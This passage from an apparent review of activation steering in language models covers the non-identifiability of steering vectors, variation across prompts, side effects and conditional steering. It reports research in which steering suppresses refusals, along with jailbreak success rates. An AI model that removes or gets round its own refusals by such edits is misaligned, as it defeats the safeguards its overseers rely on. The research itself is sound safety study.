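Yang and colleagues' theorem about the general case uses a stricter standard. The edit can be any function, but the edited activation must be statistically independent of the label, so that no classifier could recover the label from it. The theorem assumes that activations have finite variance and carry some information about the label, and it measures damage as the average squared distance between the edited and original activations. It states that the least damaging edit replaces every activation with the overall average, which erases all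 the information the activations carried about the request.

A small counterexample shows that the theorem is false as stated. Let each activation consist of two independent numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The first gives the harmfulness label and the second gives the language of the request. Setting the first number to 0 removes all information about harm, keeps the language and causes damage of 1. Setting both numbers to 0, the average value of each, causes damage of 2. The proof fails because it treats the edited and original activations as unrelated once the label is known, but here they share their second number.

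Faithful removal can still be impossible in a particular model if harmfulness is correlated with other information. For example, if requests about weapons are harmful more often than other requests, the topic is evidence of harm, so an activation that is independent of harmfulness can't keep full information about the topic. How much harmless information the model must lose depends on how strongly that information predicts harm. This also applies to linear representations.

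Complete erasure would also defeat the purpose for a developer who wants the model to refuse only harmful requests. If the activations reaching the later layers carried no information about harm, the model would refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often.

### Different vectors with the same effect

The firework question is at (3, 2). Adding (0.6, 0.8) moves it to (3.6, 2.8), and adding (−1, 2) moves it to (2, 4). Both points score 4.4, so the model refuses either way. The two vectors are 63 degrees apart, but their difference, (−1.6, 1.2), has no effect on refusal because 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0, so no test of refusals could show which vector the developer had added.

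Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this argument. A model gives every possible next token a score. For a small enough push, steering changes these scores in proportion to its strength α:

scores(x + αv) ≈ scores(x) + αJv

The matrix J gives the rate at which each score changes with each number in the activation. If a nonzero vector n has no effect, so that Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, and v and v + n give the same output. The same is true of v plus any multiple of n, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

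The algebra is right, but J varies with the prompt. To be undetectable, n must have no effect on any prompt, a much stricter condition than having no effect on one. There are also far more possible tokens than numbers in an activation, so J may not have any direction with exactly zero effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector as the difference in means over 50 pairs of prompts, then added a random perpendicular vector to it. Classifiers scored how strongly the outputs showed the trait. They compared the scores from the original and altered vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors, Cohen's d averaged 0.12 in Llama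 and 0.13 in Qwen.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each difference in means with the direction along which activations varied most. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but no gap in trait scores exceeded 0.26. However, small gaps could also mean that both vectors were equally ineffective. Another test, across different kinds of prompt, did not show equivalence for every trait. Adding a perpendicular vector produced gaps of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

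Their measurements of next-token scores show that the vectors aren't strictly equivalent. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector changed the scores 85 to 105% as much as steering did. In Llama, it changed them 54 to 84% as much.

Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores more than adding a vector to it did. But two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times as far apart as either is long, so if the added vector had the same effect as any other random vector, we would expect adding it to change the scores 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 times as much as the replacement. The measured ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama, where the steering vector itself had more effect than a random one.

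The experiments show that many vectors get similar scores on a particular test, but not that they produce the same output. This still undermines the inference that a vector is the model's representation of truth because it makes the model more truthful. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that steering still works, and call the limitation "representational, not functional".

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern with a different method. Braun phrased the training prompts in seven ways, and the resulting steering vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

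### How results vary between prompts

Steering can work on average and still fail on many prompts. Daniel Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that a standard steering vector pushed behaviour the wrong way on 30 to 50% of inputs, according to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026). *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that a fixed strength can be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that results also depend on the concept, the prompt template, the dataset and the layer.

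Braun studied why steering is more reliable for some behaviours than others, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each training pair gives a difference in activation, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and where positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector.

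When the pairs agree only weakly, the steering vector, which averages their differences, resembles none of them closely. If two typical differences have a cosine of c, each has a cosine of about √c with the average of many of them. When c is 0.09, this is only 0.3. Braun concludes that a straight line is a poor approximation to some behaviours. Weak agreement could also mean that the training pairs vary in topic or wording as well as in the behaviour, so a developer should check the examples before rejecting a linear approximation.

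*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that changing only the text and position from which researchers computed a vector substantially changed how well it steered three models. The best vectors came from points where the model was about to produce the behaviour, rather than from text that already showed it.

### Small parts with large effects

Azizi and colleagues measured how sensitive a model is to small changes in a steering vector. They steered Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B for sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, at three layers in each model. They measured sensitivity by curvature, which is how sharply the model's error on a target word bends as the vector moves in a given direction. The condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, would be 1 if the model were equally sensitive in every direction. It ranged from 50 to 3,727.

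They then removed the part of each vector that lay along the 15 most sensitive directions. This part made up only 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length, or 10 to 22% of its length. The cleaned vector worked better in all 25 comparisons of generated text.

This part can have a large effect on refusal. Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests without steering. A standard vector meant to increase refusals lowered the rate to between 36 and 44%, depending on the layer, while the cleaned vector raised it to between 88 and 98%. In Llama, the rate was 62% without steering, 24 to 52% with the standard vector and 74 to 76% with the cleaned one. Wherever the standard vector backfired, the cleaned vector outperformed it by 23 to 38 percentage points even when the standard vector's sign was reversed.

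So a difference in means can fail the stability condition badly. But the standard vectors came from only 20 pairs of examples, and larger samples might have given better ones.

### Side effects

A vector that reliably changes the target behaviour may also change others. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 18 datasets covering nine areas, including bias, hallucination, reasoning and social behaviour. It tests five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using them to suppress refusals, reduce hallucination or reduce bias.

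Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and attempts to prolong a conversation, worsened most, by up to 76%. Suppressing refusals reduced performance on commonsense moral questions by up to 26%. Depending on the model, steering against hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left.

These are the worst results from many combinations of method, model and target, so typical effects are smaller. Siu and colleagues' average measure of side effects exceeded 10% for social behaviour and moral or political judgement in Llama, and was about 5% in the other models. For reasoning, it stayed below 2%. The refusal results come from removing refusals. Siu and colleagues left out the opposite intervention, which would aim to make a model safer, because it tends to make models refuse everything.

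Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, mapped side effects more systematically. They steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B towards about 50 behaviours each and had another model score the replies on 67 behaviours. Steering towards each behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

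The angle between two steering vectors predicted these effects poorly, with even the best variant of cosine similarity explaining at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that side effects aren't symmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26% had opposite signs.

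This can happen because the direction that produces a behaviour may differ from the direction that detects it. Suppose steering towards A adds (1, 0) to an activation (x₁, x₂) and steering towards B adds (0, 1), while the model's output shows A with strength x₁ − 0.5x₂ and B with strength 0.5x₁ + x₂. Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1, but steering towards A also raises B by 0.5, and steering towards B lowers A by 0.5. Neither side effect can be predicted from the cosine between the two steering vectors, which is 0.

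### Why an imperfect control may be enough

A vector can control a model's behaviour without matching a concept. The 11 refusal directions in Joad and colleagues' study were almost interchangeable as controls, and some of Abootorabi and colleagues' vectors steered values without reflecting how the values relate. If several vectors produce the behaviour a developer wants, the developer can use any of them. Only the behaviour then needs to be unique, and the developer can test it.

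Many narrow behaviours seem controllable in this sense. Ong and colleagues found a vector that reliably moved the behaviour in the intended direction for 47 to 52 of their 67 behaviours, depending on the model. The side effects were also fairly reproducible: maps of them made from separate halves of the prompts correlated at 0.73 to 0.86. So results that look erratic on single prompts can be stable on average.

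Ong and colleagues could also partly predict the side effects without steering. They learned from ordinary text how activations at one layer relate to those a few layers later, and used this to estimate what a steering vector would become by the time it reached their probes. For the tenth of side effects they predicted would be largest, they got the direction of change right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

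A request with a fixed test could therefore come close to meeting all of Hadamard's conditions. For example, a company might want to raise a classifier's average formality score for customer emails by 0.2 while losing no more than one percentage point of accuracy on maths questions. Finding one vector that passes shows that a solution exists. The solution doesn't need to be unique, because the company can use any vector that passes. Repeating the test with new emails and a vector computed from new examples shows whether the solution is stable.

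This defence is weaker for values such as harmlessness. People want a model to remain harmless in situations nobody has tested, and two vectors with equal test scores may have different effects there. Venkatesh and Kurapath's next-token measurements show how much can change while a trait score stays nearly the same.

### Adding constraints

A further constraint can make the vector itself unique. The simplest is to choose the shortest vector that has the desired effect, which is (0.6, 0.8) in the toy model. This doesn't show that the vector means anything, because lengths, like angles, depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we halve the second number of every activation, as in the first section, the shortest such vector corresponds to about (0.21, 1.10) on the original scale.

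Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use a constraint more closely tied to meaning. They take pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", and look for a set of directions that explains the difference in activations within each pair using as few concept changes as possible.

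Suppose harm adds a vector h to the activation and topic adds a vector t. The directions h + t and h − t can describe every activation just as well as h and t can. But if two inputs differ only in harm, describing the difference takes changes along both h + t and h − t, while it takes only one change along h. If we prefer descriptions with fewer changes, we should therefore choose h and t.

Joshi and colleagues prove that the steering vectors are then unique, apart from order and scale, under several assumptions. Activations must be a linear function of the concepts. The concepts that vary must have independent directions, so there can't be more of them than dimensions. The pairs must be varied enough that each concept stays fixed in some pairs while the others change. For example, if harmful requests always used alarming words and harmless ones never did, we couldn't separate harm from vocabulary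 with any amount of such data.

According to the proof, uniqueness depends partly on the data, which researchers can improve. But the proof doesn't guarantee that any recovered direction matches what people mean by harm. If people use several concepts of harm, the method might recover several directions, and a developer would still have to choose among them.

### Alternatives to one direction

If a developer always adds 2 units of one vector and 3 of another, the sum is a single vector. Using several directions therefore gives more control than using one only if their strengths vary with the input, they act at different layers, or the developer removes them instead of adding them, as with the refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B.

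LAT, one of the methods in SteeringSafety, adds a separate direction at each of several layers. When LAT was used to reduce bias, its ratio of intended effect to side effects was above 7 in Gemma and Qwen, the best of any method, although the intended effect was small. When it was used to suppress refusals, its ratio was between −0.73 and 0.31, while methods that removed a single direction mostly scored between 4.6 and 9.7.

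Making the strength depend on the input addresses a more basic limitation:

x′ = x + α(x)u

Steering with a variable strength α(x), unlike fixed steering, can correct both wrong refusals and wrong answers if α(x) is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. Siu and colleagues tested a simpler version that steers only when the prompt's activation resembles a stored example vector. When suppressing refusals, it matched the strongest unconditional steering with much smaller side effects. It did worse for bias because the bias prompts were too similar to ordinary ones, so it steered when it shouldn't have. Conditional steering therefore needs a good detector, and building one involves the same difficulties as probes.

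A third option is to train a model to reason explicitly about harm. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite refusals to name the unsafe concepts in the request and check them before declining. They then trained the model on 10,000 harmful requests and 60,000 helpful examples using LoFiT, a method that learns small vectors to add inside the model. The table compares the results in Llama 3.1 8B with those of two methods that edit activations without training. These are conditional steering, which Siu and colleagues also tested, and affine editing, which shifts activations along a single direction.

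| Method | Successful attacks, average of six kinds | Maths and coding score |
|---|---|---|
| LoFiT, ordinary refusals | 44.9% | 43.6% |
| LoFiT, explicit reasoning | 10.4% | 44.3% |
| Conditional steering | 40.5% | 43.9% |
| Affine editing | 9.3% | 7.3% |

Explicit reasoning gave nearly as much protection as affine editing without ruining the model's other abilities. It also reduced wrong refusals in Qwen 2.5 7B from 32.8% to 21.2% of safe XSTest prompts. But 36% of attacks disguised as computer code still succeeded against Llama.

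Yang and colleagues also replaced the specific concepts in the reasoning with one general phrase, such as "violation of ethical guidelines". Every kind of attack then succeeded more often. This suggests that learning which kind of harm is at stake helps the model more than applying a single label to every harm.

The reason the training works is less clear. Yang and colleagues argue that it gathers information about harm into a linear subspace, but their derivation assumes that activations vary about equally in all directions. Reblitz-Richardson measured only 8 to 15 effective dimensions, which suggests that this assumption doesn't hold.

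### What a request for control must specify

To make a request such as "make the model less harmful" well-posed, a developer would need to specify:

- whose judgement defines harm, and how to settle cases on which those people disagree;
- which behaviour should change, by how much, and on what share of individual prompts it may move the wrong way;
- the languages, lengths of conversation and roles in which the change must hold;
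- the model, the layer, the tokens and the range of strengths;
- which other behaviours must stay the same, how much each may change, and which takes priority when two requirements conflict;
- a rule for choosing between vectors that pass, such as the smallest total change on a named set of other tests;
- how much the results may differ when someone computes the vector again from new examples;
- what to do if no vector passes, such as relaxing a particular requirement or training the model instead.
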